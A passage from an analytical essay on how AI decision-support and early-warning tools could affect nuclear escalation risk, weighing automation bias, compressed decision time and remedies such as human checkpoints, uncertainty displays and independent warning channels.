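The days before a launch have no such fixed schedule, because each side is responding to the other's moves. If one side analyses intelligence and moves its forces in an hour instead of a day, the other has to respond faster or risk falling behind. Conventional war gives some idea of how commanders use the time they save. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, AI software that helps the US military find targets. US Central Command reportedly used it against Iran in 2026 to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.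 Commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets. That may have been what they wanted, but it gives reason to doubt that faster tools will lead to longer deliberation.

The danger varies between countries. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI argues that a shorter timeline matters most for states, such as Russia and the United States, that can launch on warning, before an incoming missile lands. France has no such policy, and SIPRI expects states such as India, which usually store warheads apart from their missiles, to take longer to launch. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. A group takes longer to decide, but its members can question a false warning unless they have all read the same summary.

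### Testing the workshop's ranking of risks

The workshop's participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance, force management or rule-based early warning. They rated communications and intelligence as riskier, and thought generative AI would increase the risk in those areas. They rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier still.

One of the workshop's own observations offers a better way to sort these uses. Presenters noted that an output is less worrying when nobody has to act on it quickly and people can check it. Adding where the output goes gives three tests:

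| Use | Workshop's ranking | Where the output goes | How soon people use it | Whether they can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure forecast that adds inspections | Lower | A maintenance crew | Days or weeks | Yes, by opening the unit |
| Rule-based launch warning | Lower | A warning crew, then perhaps the president | Minutes | Partly, against another sensor |
| Summary of intelligence reports | Middle, higher with generative AI | Analysts, then advisers | Days, or minutes in a crisis | Yes, if they have the originals and time to read them |
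| War plan drafted in peacetime | Higher | Planners, then the president's list of options | Months or years | Partly, but no nuclear war exists to compare it with |
| Prediction of a rival's intentions in a crisis | Higher | The president and advisers | Minutes | Hardly at all |

The first and last rows support the workshop's ranking. Launch warning again looks riskier than participants thought, because its output can reach the president within minutes. Readable rules help engineers find mistakes beforehand, but they help a crew much less during an alarm.

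The risk of using AI in planning is harder to judge. A planning tool that underestimated civilian deaths, for example, could leave an error in the plan for years. Experts can spend months reviewing a plan in peacetime, which makes this use seem safer than launch warning, but a president may first see the resulting options with only minutes to choose and no time for anyone to re-examine the assumptions behind them.

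Intelligence summaries could move from one end of the ranking to the other in a single day. The same tool might be fairly safe when an analyst has all afternoon to read the original reports, and dangerous during a crisis that evening. A fixed list of safe and unsafe uses would not reflect this change, so it would be more accurate to approve a tool for specified conditions, such as "only when the reader has at least an hour".

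### The cost of doing without

People also make serious mistakes without machines, or by ignoring them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on its own mistaken judgement. The crew might not have fired if it had trusted the system more.

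*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing more data than people can under time pressure. Agahi adds that AI could spot unusual sensor readings that point to a faulty instrument. Even Patriot's record gives this view some support. The Defense Science Board judged that the system probably stopped all nine missiles it engaged, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Hawley thinks defending against a large number of missiles clearly requires a high degree of automation, because people could not keep up.

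Whether a tool that reduces false alarms makes a mistaken launch less likely depends partly on how people respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose a warning crew faces one serious false alarm a year and wrongly passes on one in 100 as genuine. That is one mistaken warning a century. A tool then cuts false alarms to one in ten years, but the crew trusts the new alarms more:

| Share of false alarms the crew accepts | Mistaken warnings |
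|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as before | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 years |

A tool that cuts false alarms tenfold will reduce the number a crew accepts, unless the crew becomes at least ten times as likely to accept each one. The same rule holds for any other factor: the crew's likelihood of accepting a false alarm must rise by less than the factor by which false alarms fall. Military testers could measure the drop in false alarms with recorded data and the change in the crew's behavior in a simulator. The published experiments do not show which change is larger, because they did not follow one group of people as its tool became more reliable.

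People often cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as a reason to rely on human judgement. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) calls it the most famous near-accident involving automation, and SIPRI uses it to illustrate the importance of human judgement. Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the warning to be false, but one correct decision cannot show how often officers would catch a false alarm. Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. An officer who had seen a system give correct warnings for twenty years might have found a false one much harder to dismiss.

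### A low priority that still matters

Scharre and Depp gave a fairly reassuring account in June 2026. They ranked nuclear operations low among the Pentagon's uses of AI and described China's 2024 commitment to human control as a "valuable first step". SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative seem more worried. SIPRI argues that AI may do more harm by weakening the conditions people need to exercise judgement than by removing people from decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

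These views are more compatible than they seem, because AI could shape what the president hears even if nuclear operations remain a low priority. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in the war with Iran. SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative expect intelligence analysis to be one of the main ways AI influences nuclear decisions.

SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative give the more worrying account, describing how an error could spread, but neither identifies a case in which an AI assessment distorted a nuclear decision. The Patriot shootdowns and the experiments make their account plausible but do not show how likely such an error is. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's current priorities, which could change quickly.

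### Keeping the doubt attached

Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, along with transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. Patriot's standby rule was such a checkpoint, and it failed because the officer in charge did not know, or forgot, what the system would do next. A checkpoint therefore works only if the person there knows what the system will do once they approve and has some evidence for deciding whether to approve. Logs would help investigators trace an error afterwards, but a crew in a crisis would rarely have time to read them.

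Another remedy is to include the tool's uncertainty in the briefing. A bare score does this poorly because people may mistake it for a probability. "About 999 in 1,000 alarms like this have been false" is much clearer, though that figure comes from peacetime and may be too reassuring in a grave crisis. More explanation does not always help. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs encourage people to check the output themselves. The display might show the raw track first and reveal the classifier's label only after the officer has recorded a judgement. This would take several seconds, but it would preserve an opinion that the tool had not influenced.

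Simulator sessions in which the tool fails or is switched off may also help, but the experience with Patriot is mixed. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blamed short training and frequent job changes, and noted that extreme situations are hard to train for. Practice probably helps most with the kinds of error instructors anticipate.

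Independent channels have the best record in nuclear warning. In 1979, officers recognised that the reported attack was false because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. SIPRI recommends training people to cross-check information from several sources and systems. An independent channel has to bypass the tools as well as come from another sensor, and somebody has to staff it through the many years when it seems unnecessary. In the invented case, an officer with a direct telephone line to the radar station could have learned in one call that the echo was faint and that the radar had searched there only because of the satellite's alert.
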